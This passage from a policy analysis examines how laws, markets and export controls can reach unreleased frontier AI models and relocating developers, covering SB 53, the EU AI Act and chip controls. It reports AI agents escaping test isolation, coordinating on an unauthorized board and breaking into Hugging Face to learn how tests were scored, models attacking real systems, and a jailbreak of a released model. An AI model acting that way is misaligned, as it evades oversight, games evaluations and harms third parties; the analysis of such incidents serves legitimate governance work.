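These amounts overstate the cost of withdrawing, because a developer that stops serving Europeans also stops paying for the computing they use. OpenAI's gross margin, the part of its revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services, was 39 percent. If it earned a tenth of its revenue in Europe at that margin, leaving would cost it about $0.9 billion a year, or less if other customers used the idle chips. But both companies were growing fast, so they would also give up a market that could soon be worth much more.

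Even the lowest of these figures is large compared with the cost of paperwork. Song's article cites an estimate of €29,300 a year to keep one high-risk system compliant. A company with a thousand such systems would pay about €29 million a year, which might ruin a start-up but would hardly affect OpenAI's decision to stay. Staying could still be worthwhile even if safety tests cost far more.

A mandate that slowed training would be different, because the delay would affect sales in every country. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July 2026 to $80 billion at the end of October. If a mandate had delayed all that growth by about three months, annualized revenue would have been about $15 billion lower, which is more than a 20 percent European share would bring in. This is an extreme case, since Anthropic's existing models would have kept attracting customers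 during the delay. But it shows why a developer might accept expensive tests and still refuse a long pause. It also suggests that several large markets would have to impose the same pause before developers found it cheaper to comply than to leave.

### A standard that nobody can meet yet

A mandate might demand an assurance that no developer can give, such as strong evidence that a model would never try to escape its developer's control. The American emissions standards of 1970 also required something carmakers could not yet do, but carmakers had a target they could measure, and Honda reached it within two years of the law. There is no agreed test for whether a very capable model will remain under control in every situation, so a developer might spend a great deal without learning whether it was close to complying.

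As long as no developer could meet the mandate, making a separate version would not help. The regulator would have to keep every new frontier model off the market or relax the rule, as the EPA did for the carmakers. If one developer complied, the threat to exclude the others would become much more credible, because customers could buy from that developer instead.

Apple's dispute with the Commission resembles this on a small scale. Apple said it could not safely meet the Commission's demand at launch and asked for 18 months, but the Commission did not accept the plan. Apple could hold out because it was withholding only one feature and could keep selling the phone. An AI developer could similarly keep its newest model out of Europe and continue selling the previous one there. It would lose only the customers unwilling to settle for the older model.

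## Can a law reach a model that is never sold?

The Clean Air Act could apply only when carmakers tried to sell or import a car and still prevent nearly all the smog from cars, because unsold cars cause almost no pollution. But a frontier model can do harm before it has any customers, because thieves can steal its weights during training and a model under test can attack other people's computers. The developer may also use the model internally for months, or never release it at all.

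### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents were supposed to be isolated. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the test was scored.

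Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between July 30 and September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it reports that its Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

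None of these intrusions involved a sale. A ban on selling the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have protected the company, because OpenAI was testing them. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit can make a developer pay for harm even if it has sold nothing, but only after the harm has happened.

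A rule on sales can still influence how a developer tests a model if it makes careful testing a condition of selling that model later. This works on a developer that intends to sell, but not if the model is worth more to the developer for internal use than for sale. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on financial markets. Such a developer would lose nothing if a government barred the model from sale.

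The government could recover its leverage by barring a company that mishandles an unreleased model from selling its released ones. Such a rule would regulate the company more than any particular model.

### The research exemption

The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over these incidents. Some lawyers doubt that it has the power to act, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development that a company carries out before it puts a model on the market. This exemption seems to cover a developer that checks in its own laboratory whether an unreleased model can hack. The exemption also makes sense, because nobody could test a model for dangerous abilities if they first had to show that it had none.

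The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose. The agents reached Hugging Face's servers, but neither company appears to have meant its agents to reach outside systems, so this exception is a poor fit.

The Commission has a better argument if a model was already on sale in Europe when the developer tested it. The exemption covers only what happens before a model reaches the market, and providers of highly capable models must keep assessing and reducing their risks after that. One of the act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, apparently even if the developer uses them only internally. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles but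 not to override them.

If the Commission wins that argument, it will be because these companies sell models in Europe. A developer that sold no models there could run the same tests without having to explain them to the Commission.

### Three laws that start with the developer

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to companies because they train frontier models. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much computing power. The count includes later fine-tuning. A developer therefore comes under the law during the training run, whether or not it plans to sell the model. It counts as a "large" frontier developer, with more duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

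New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, known as SB 315, use much the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They differ mainly in the connection to the state they require and in who checks compliance.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
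|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Annual revenue of a "large" developer | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Link to the state | None stated | Someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York | None stated for most duties; the duty to register depends on activity at least partly in Illinois |
| Internal use | Safety framework must cover it; regular risk summaries go to the state | Safety framework must cover it | As in California, with a yearly outside audit |
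| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

The Illinois entries on registration and incidents follow the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as the state Senate passed it in May 2026. Under that version, a large developer must file a disclosure statement every year if any part of its work on a frontier model, from training it to running it for users, takes place in Illinois. A chatbot that answers a user in Chicago presumably meets that test, but a model trained and used only in Texas does not, unless perhaps some of the engineers work in Illinois.

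Dunne (2026) writes that the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated, with California covering transparency, New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding audits. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls New York's quick alignment with California the "Sacramento Effect". It resembles the de jure California effect, except that New York lowered its standard. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. Illinois then went further than California by requiring audits.

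### What developers owe before release

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, but it defines deploying as making the model available to a third party for use, so the rule does not apply to a model they keep to themselves. The law's other main requirement, that large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, does cover such models. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight.

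Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The frameworks that New York requires of developers must address the same risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

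None of the three laws sets a safety standard that a model must meet before its developer may continue training it or start using it. The developer writes its own framework, which the law then requires it to follow. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But it is harder to catch a company breaking a vague framework. Illinois's audits only partly solve this, because the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe.

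SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Under its definition of a critical safety incident, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The only other category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents' message board might qualify, but OpenAI could dispute both the deception and the added risk. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

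A developer that never sells anything could escape most of the law. The duties on internal use apply only to large developers, and a laboratory funded by investors can train a frontier model without any revenue. When Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started the company Safe Superintelligence in 2024, he said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. If a company like that crossed the compute threshold, it would have to report critical incidents to California and could not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But it would not need a framework or face the law's fines, which apply only to large developers.

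The fines are small even for those. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. SB 53 also does not let the state bar a developer's models from California, the kind of threat that made the emissions standards effective. Anthropic would have far more to lose from a law that could suspend its sales.

### The case for regulating the company

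Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, not to particular models or uses. Their proposal would cover, for example, any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. A spending threshold like this would cover a well-funded laboratory even if it sold nothing.

They object to relying on the amount of computing power used for training because it is an increasingly poor measure of what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, wrote better code than many much larger frontier models. The amount is also becoming hard to define. Suppose a model over the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a successor with much less computing power. A legislature would have to decide whether the successor counts, and companies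 would have a reason to design their training so that the successor did not count.

SB 53 has this problem because its definition of a frontier developer still depends on training compute. An earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered. The legislature removed that power and asked the state's technology department for yearly recommendations instead, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

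Some dangers also come from how a company works rather than from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a developer that guards its algorithms so badly that a foreign government steals them, or fails to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models can be more dangerous together than apart, for example if a capable agent that lacks knowledge of how to make biological weapons is combined with a weak model that has the knowledge but cannot act on it.

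They compare AI developers with banks. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank starts to manage itself badly, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve one drug at a time. The incidents of 2026 support the comparison. Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a configuration error, which an inspector could have found by examining the test environment but not by examining the model.

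Timing is another reason to supervise the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that a model that becomes deceptive will probably do so during training, when its abilities are hardest to measure. A law that applied only after a developer had found a dangerous ability would give developers a reason not to look for one. If the law covers the company from the start, looking brings no new duties.

A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and SB 53 adds together the revenue of a developer's affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried that dangerous abilities will spread to companies too small for the law to cover, and they admit they have no very good answer.

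A law that regulates companies can reach a model trained in a foreign data center. If OpenAI trained its next model in Abu Dhabi and never released it, SB 53 would still apply, because it covers whoever trains the model and has no provision about where the chips are. OpenAI would have to relocate the company itself to avoid the law.

### California as home and as market

California's power to regulate cars came almost entirely from its buyers. Few carmakers had their headquarters in the state, and a company in Detroit or Toyota City could not escape the rules by moving. In AI, California is also home to many of the companies it wants to regulate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) said this gave the state both the ability and the responsibility to act. Governor Newsom had requested the report when he vetoed SB 1047.

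California's market is large, but developers could do without it more easily than carmakers could do without the states that share its emissions rules. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation* put the state's share of American economic output at 14.5 percent. If a developer earned half its income in the United States, and its sales in each state were proportional to that state's economic output, California would provide about 7 of every 100 it earned. New York and Illinois would add roughly 6 more. With the costs in the earlier worked example, California alone could make a developer accept a compliance cost of 5, but not 10.

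California has power over the developers based there that it never had over most carmakers. Under American law, a court can hear almost any claim against a company in the state where it has its head office, including claims about what the company did elsewhere. California can therefore enforce SB 53 against OpenAI over a model that runs only on a server in Texas. Its officials can also question employees who live in the state, and its whistleblower rules protect those employees if they come forward.

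That power lasts only while the company stays. A rule that depends on the developer's location can impose no greater burden than leaving would. For an AI company, that burden is mainly the loss of researchers who refuse to go. The loss may well be large, but moving to Austin would be easier than moving to Abu Dhabi, since nobody would need a visa and the company would remain American.

### How much of SB 53 would follow a company to Texas?

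If a large developer moved its head office and all its staff from San Francisco to Austin but kept selling to Californians, nothing in SB 53 would exempt it, because the law's definition of a developer does not mention California. Senator Wiener answered warnings about SB 1047 by saying that companies could not escape it by leaving, and in that respect his answer also applies to SB 53. But California would have to persuade a court that it could enforce the law against a Texas company.

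A court outside a company's home state can generally hear only claims connected with the company's business in the court's state. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), which involved a woman who died in Montana in a Ford Explorer that the company had originally sold in Washington State. The Court let the case go ahead in Montana because Ford had advertised, sold and serviced Explorers there for years. By that reasoning, California could sue the departed developer in its own courts over a model that the developer sold to Californians. It would have much more difficulty if the developer had used the model only inside its Austin office.

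Another obstacle is that California courts presume a state law does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant it to, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), a case about overtime pay. SB 53 has no geographic limit. A judge could take that as a sign that the legislature meant the law to apply everywhere, or could decide that the legislature had not considered the question.

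The table gives a prediction for each duty.

| Duty under SB 53 | The developer leaves but still sells in California | The developer leaves and stops selling there |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | Binding | Probably unenforceable |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Probably binding for models sold in California | Probably unenforceable |
| Report critical incidents | Probably binding for models sold in California, doubtful for others | Doubtful, unless the incident harms people in California |
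| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Doubtful | Probably unenforceable |
| Protect whistleblowers | Doubtful for staff in Texas | Doubtful for staff in Texas |

California would be most likely to lose the duties that reach unsold models. A legislature could strengthen them by making them conditions of sale, so that no company could offer any model to Californians unless it also reported on the models it used internally. A company that refused would then risk its Californian income, wherever its office was.

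### Pigs and the commerce clause

The closest precedent for such a condition is Proposition 12, which California voters passed in 2018. It bans the sale in the state of pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork, nearly all of it from outside the state, so most of the farmers who had to change their barns were in other states.

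Farmers' groups sued under the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that limits state laws that interfere with trade between states. Courts have drawn it from Congress's constitutional power over that trade. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for California. It held that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how people do business elsewhere, and that the doctrine mainly prevents states from favoring their own companies. But six justices kept an older test, under which a court may strike down a law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

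The ruling helps California in two ways. SB 53 does not favor local companies, since the developers it affects most are based in the state. And a rule on how a company trains the models it sells in California would resemble a rule on how farmers raise the pigs they sell there. The Court distinguished such rules from laws that directly control out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. SB 53 would come close to being such a law if California enforced it against a Texas developer with no Californian customers.

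A real training mandate would be harder to defend than the present law, because publishing a framework is only a small burden on a developer. A farmer can keep some pigs in larger pens for the Californian market, but a developer can hardly pause a training run for Californians alone, so one state would in effect be setting the pace of training for the whole country. Developers cannot cheaply confine a training standard to one market, which makes the standard likely to spread but also increases the burden that a court would weigh.

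Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, think many state AI bills already go too far. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with stakes in AI companies. They would have Congress govern the national AI market and let states police harmful uses within their borders. This division would leave an unreleased model entirely to the federal government, because no customer in any state is using it yet. Frazier told a House committee in September 2025 that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development.

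California's car standards are much safer from such challenges. Congress can permit states to burden interstate trade, and it did so for cars when it created the waiver. California does not have to ask the federal government before it regulates an AI developer, but no federal law gives it similar permission for AI, so it has no act of Congress to cite if a developer sues.

### Attempts at federal preemption

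Congress could end the argument by overriding the state laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. On December 11 that year, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, according to the UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Six months later, Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were regulating AI more and more while Congress had stalled.

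In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. The federal duties closely follow those in the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The ban's wording matters for unsold models because a state that could regulate only how people use AI would lose its authority over training and much of its authority over testing. The federal rules would have to cover both.

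OpenAI published its own plan in the same week, proposing that Congress adopt the main elements of the state laws and then preempt them. The company called this "reverse federalism". Khan (2026) warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that preemption could take effect at once, whereas the federal government would need years to develop some of the tests the plan relies on. If preemption came first, developers might for a time be subject to neither state rules nor working federal ones.

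OpenAI's plan would require a federal evaluation before release, but the evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed a deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system that would let the government stop or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. As Khan describes them, both checks concern a model's release, so a developer that kept a model for internal use might never face either. OpenAI's plan would also require companies to evaluate risks such as loss of control and to track how much AI is speeding up its own development. Those duties could reach an unreleased model, although Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure either risk.

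In October, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the state laws with a single national one. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California can also let developers meet the law's incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that is at least as strict.

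A federal law would be harder to escape by moving than a state one. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would still be bound by it, and Congress can also regulate what American companies do abroad. Since 1977 the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act has made it a crime for them to bribe foreign officials anywhere in the world. A federal mandate could likewise cover a model that an American developer trained in a data center in Abu Dhabi and never sold. To avoid the mandate, the developer would have to stop being an American company, and probably stop doing business in the United States as well.

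## Can export controls and control of computing power reach training in other countries?

A developer that had cut both ties would still need chips, and very few companies can supply enough of them for frontier training. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for training. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines from a handful of suppliers in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. A government with authority over any of these companies can affect training in countries where it has no other power.

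In the earlier worked example, a country that barred the developer from its market could cut the developer's yearly income of 100 by 20. Suppose that without American chips, the developer could train only weaker models and would earn 40. To keep its supply of chips, it would accept a mandate that cost it up to 60. Control of computing power also works on a laboratory that sells nothing or gives its weights away, because it needs the chips just as much.

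### Licenses for chips

The United States uses export controls more than any other country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which sensitive goods and technologies companies may send abroad, and since October 2022 it has required a license to ship the most advanced AI chips to China. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a license to supply these chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to Malaysia or Germany. After the Bureau stopped enforcing a later rule in 2025, traders were unsure whether the headquarters requirement still applied, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The Bureau confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it did (Quartz, 2026).

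The United States has both tightened and loosened its export controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The law firm Baker McKenzie links this change to President Trump's decision to allow such sales in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

In November the Bureau changed direction again. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau also restored earlier requirements for a longer list of countries, including the United Arab Emirates. Most of Europe is on neither list. In the five newly added countries, a qualifying company with an American headquarters or ultimate parent can still receive chips without a license if the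 exporter reports the transaction.

### Foreign chips under American law

Many AI chips travel from a factory in Taiwan to a data center elsewhere in Asia without ever entering the United States. American law covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to an advanced chip made abroad if the chip, or the plant that made it, is the direct product of certain American software or technology. Compute Law Blog gives the example of a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American design software for a customer in China. The seller needs a license from the US government. The Clean Air Act, by contrast, would not apply to a Toyota sold in Tokyo just because Toyota had designed it with American software.

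The rule is workable because so few companies make advanced chips. The Bureau needs the cooperation of TSMC, Nvidia and a few others, but it does not have to find every laboratory that might train a model. Those companies would lose far more by defying the United States than by turning away one customer. The November rule kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, so a developer in Singapore cannot avoid the license requirement by ordering from Taiwan.

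### Rented computing

A developer can also rent chips in someone else's data center, as Alibaba and ByteDance did in South-East Asia. The November rule is meant to stop companies in restricted countries from getting around the chip controls this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Bureau issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text.

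The rule controls the chips rather than the rental service. Exporters need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies to anyone who later passes the chips on, and to an owner who buys chips for other customers and then starts serving Chinese ones. Operators that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license, or they may face restrictions on future exports.

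The rule defines a significant amount as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their top speed, a realistic rate for training, those chips would take about ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that make a company a frontier developer under SB 53. The rule therefore covers far more than frontier training. A safety mandate could set a much higher limit and affect far fewer data centers.

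A more direct approach is the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by June.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, was the broadest attempt to use control of computing power to reach training in other countries. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes how it divided countries into three groups. Companies could ship chips almost freely to 18 allies but could not ship them to China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. Nearly all other countries were subject to caps. A data center company could exceed its cap if it met security standards and agreed to strict reporting, and a country could raise its cap by reaching an agreement with the US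 government. Companies from the allied group that built above the caps had to keep 75 percent of their AI computing power in allied countries.

The rule also placed the weights of some advanced models under export control for the first time. Developers could not send these weights to embargoed countries. In countries under caps, only companies from the allied group could store them, and only in data centers that met strict security standards. Weights trained abroad on American-controlled chips also came under American export law unless the developer published them, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out.

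Under this rule, a developer leaving the United States would have had few places to go. It could have moved to an allied country, but a frontier cluster anywhere else would have needed chips allowed under the cap, and the US government would still have claimed authority over any model trained on it.

Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce them. The Bureau said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, according to the research company Kharon. The rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when the Bureau removed most of it, including the control on weights, though some writers date the repeal to the 2025 announcement.

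| Lever | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licenses to send advanced chips to listed countries | In force; the Bureau extended the list in November 2026 |
| Licenses to supply Chinese-based companies anywhere | In force since November 2023 |
| Foreign direct product rule for advanced chips | In force worldwide |
| Licenses for chips in data centers that serve Chinese-based companies | In force since November 19, 2026; the Bureau is taking comments until January 2027 |
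| Worldwide chip caps and control of weights (AI Diffusion Rule) | Rescinded in November 2026; the government never enforced them |
| Remote Access Security Act | A bill that the House passed in January 2026 |
| Duty on American cloud companies to enforce AI safety rules abroad | A proposal by researchers |

### American companies in foreign data centers

The proposal in the last row relies on a principle of international law that lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies. If Microsoft runs a data center in Sweden, Sweden has authority over the site and the United States has authority over Microsoft. Researchers have suggested that governments could have data center operators keep records of large training runs, check what developers say about those runs and cut off developers that break the rules.

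Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how much computing the United States could reach in this way. In mid-2024 they searched for data center projects in 193 countries by putting a standard question about each country to Perplexity, an AI search tool. Where it found nothing clear, they used ordinary searches and industry databases. They took no data from Perplexity's summaries and manually reviewed every entry in the dataset. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with a total investment of $360 billion.

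Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. They used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity because few projects disclose how many chips they have.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
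| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran less than a fifth of the projects, but these tended to be the expensive ones. To estimate the worldwide reach of the United States, Richardson and colleagues started with a market research firm's figure that 54 percent of computing capacity is on American soil and added 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, for a total of about 76 percent. Using the share for AI projects instead of 48 percent gives a total of about 80 percent.

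These numbers are rough. More than a third of the investment had no identified operator, the dataset includes unbuilt sites, and Chinese projects are probably missing. The 54 percent also appears to describe the large data centers of big cloud companies rather than AI clusters. Epoch AI's figures for AI clusters put 75 percent of the world's AI computing performance in the United States, 15 percent in China and 10 percent elsewhere. If American companies run no AI clusters in China, the United States can reach between 75 and 85 percent through its territory and its operators, depending on how much of the 10 percent elsewhere those operators run. The estimate of 80 percent is therefore plausible, but most of it comes from computing inside the United States, with relatively little added by American operators abroad.

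They may still matter a lot for relocation, because a developer leaving in a hurry would look for a large cluster that already exists in another country, and an American company might well run it. Legal authority over the operator would not guarantee compliance, because the host country could order the operator to ignore American demands. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate with host governments, as it has over data requests under the CLOUD Act.

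### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the government used export law against a model instead of chips. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

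The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic considered the problem minor. It later reported that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

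On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that until further notice the company needed a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

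The order was a "federal ban on foreigners", as the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes it, but Americans lost access too. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company had to "abruptly disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all our customers". Its other models stayed available.

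Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block the model for everyone and knew that an order about foreigners would do it. This is consistent with an official's earlier statement to Axios that the model needed to stay locked down until the government's own security systems were stronger. Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, so it doesn't settle whether the government intended to block everyone.

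Anthropic and the government then negotiated almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

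By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, writes that the company had also promised to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick added that the department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

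A frontier developer had thus changed its safeguards and accepted continuing duties in less than three weeks, without any new law. But the order applied to finished models that customers were already using, so Anthropic could have gone on training its next model.

### Is using a model an export?

The order rested on the idea that Anthropic exports something when a person in France types a question into Fable 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds little support for this in the regulations. An export normally means sending or taking a controlled item out of the country. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses a model online receives only answers to prompts, while the model's weights and code stay on a server in, say, Virginia.

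The Bureau's past positions also make the order hard to defend. In 2016 it said that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. The House would have had little reason to pass the Remote Access Security Act if the law already covered remote use. Lutnick also cited a regulation on military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to justify an order that applied to all foreigners.

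The government could answer that a foreign company can learn a lot about a model by using it. In distillation, a developer asks another company's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. But people can also learn about a program by reverse-engineering its object code, the form that a computer runs, and the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

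Rozenshtein considers another argument, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, which could include tools for cyberattacks. This might justify requiring a license for particular answers. To justify blocking every answer, including recipes and essays, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones.

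A customer sued over the order on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The legal doubts may not help a company in Anthropic's position much, because it risks criminal penalties if it ignores an order and loses customers every day it waits for a court to rule.

Sending weights abroad is a much easier case. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", so copying them to a server in Abu Dhabi is probably an export. Companies can legally export most things without a license, and with the Diffusion Rule gone, no general rule requires one for weights. But the government can send a single company a letter requiring one, as it did in June. Export controls generally don't cover weights that a developer has already published.

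### What a departing developer would run into

Suppose a developer in San Francisco wants to escape an American safety mandate by moving to Singapore. It has a finished model and a half-trained successor, and it plans to rent a large new computing cluster there.

A developer that moved abroad would first have to take its models with it. Once the government learned of the plan, it could require a license to export the weights, effective the same day. The developer also could not quietly finish training a successor abroad, because partly trained weights are technology too. It could train a new model from scratch, but it would still need its training code and its engineers' unpublished methods, which the government might also try to control.

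A developer that moved would also need chips. An American company can currently receive advanced chips in Singapore without a license if it qualifies for the exemption. If it moved its headquarters there, it would no longer be an American company, and its supplier would need a license for every shipment. The rule therefore restricts a developer much less if it moves only its training than if it moves its headquarters. A developer moving its headquarters might get chips more easily in Austria, which invited Anthropic to Europe after the June order, because shipments there do not currently need a license. But the Bureau could change that by adding countries to its list, as it did with five in November.

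A developer that trained a new model entirely abroad, on chips it already had, would be the hardest to stop. The Diffusion Rule would have applied American law to weights created abroad if the chips used to train them were subject to it, but the Bureau has repealed that provision. Congress could still regulate the developer directly as long as it remained an American company. If it had left, the government's main remaining threat would be to withhold chips for the developer's next cluster.

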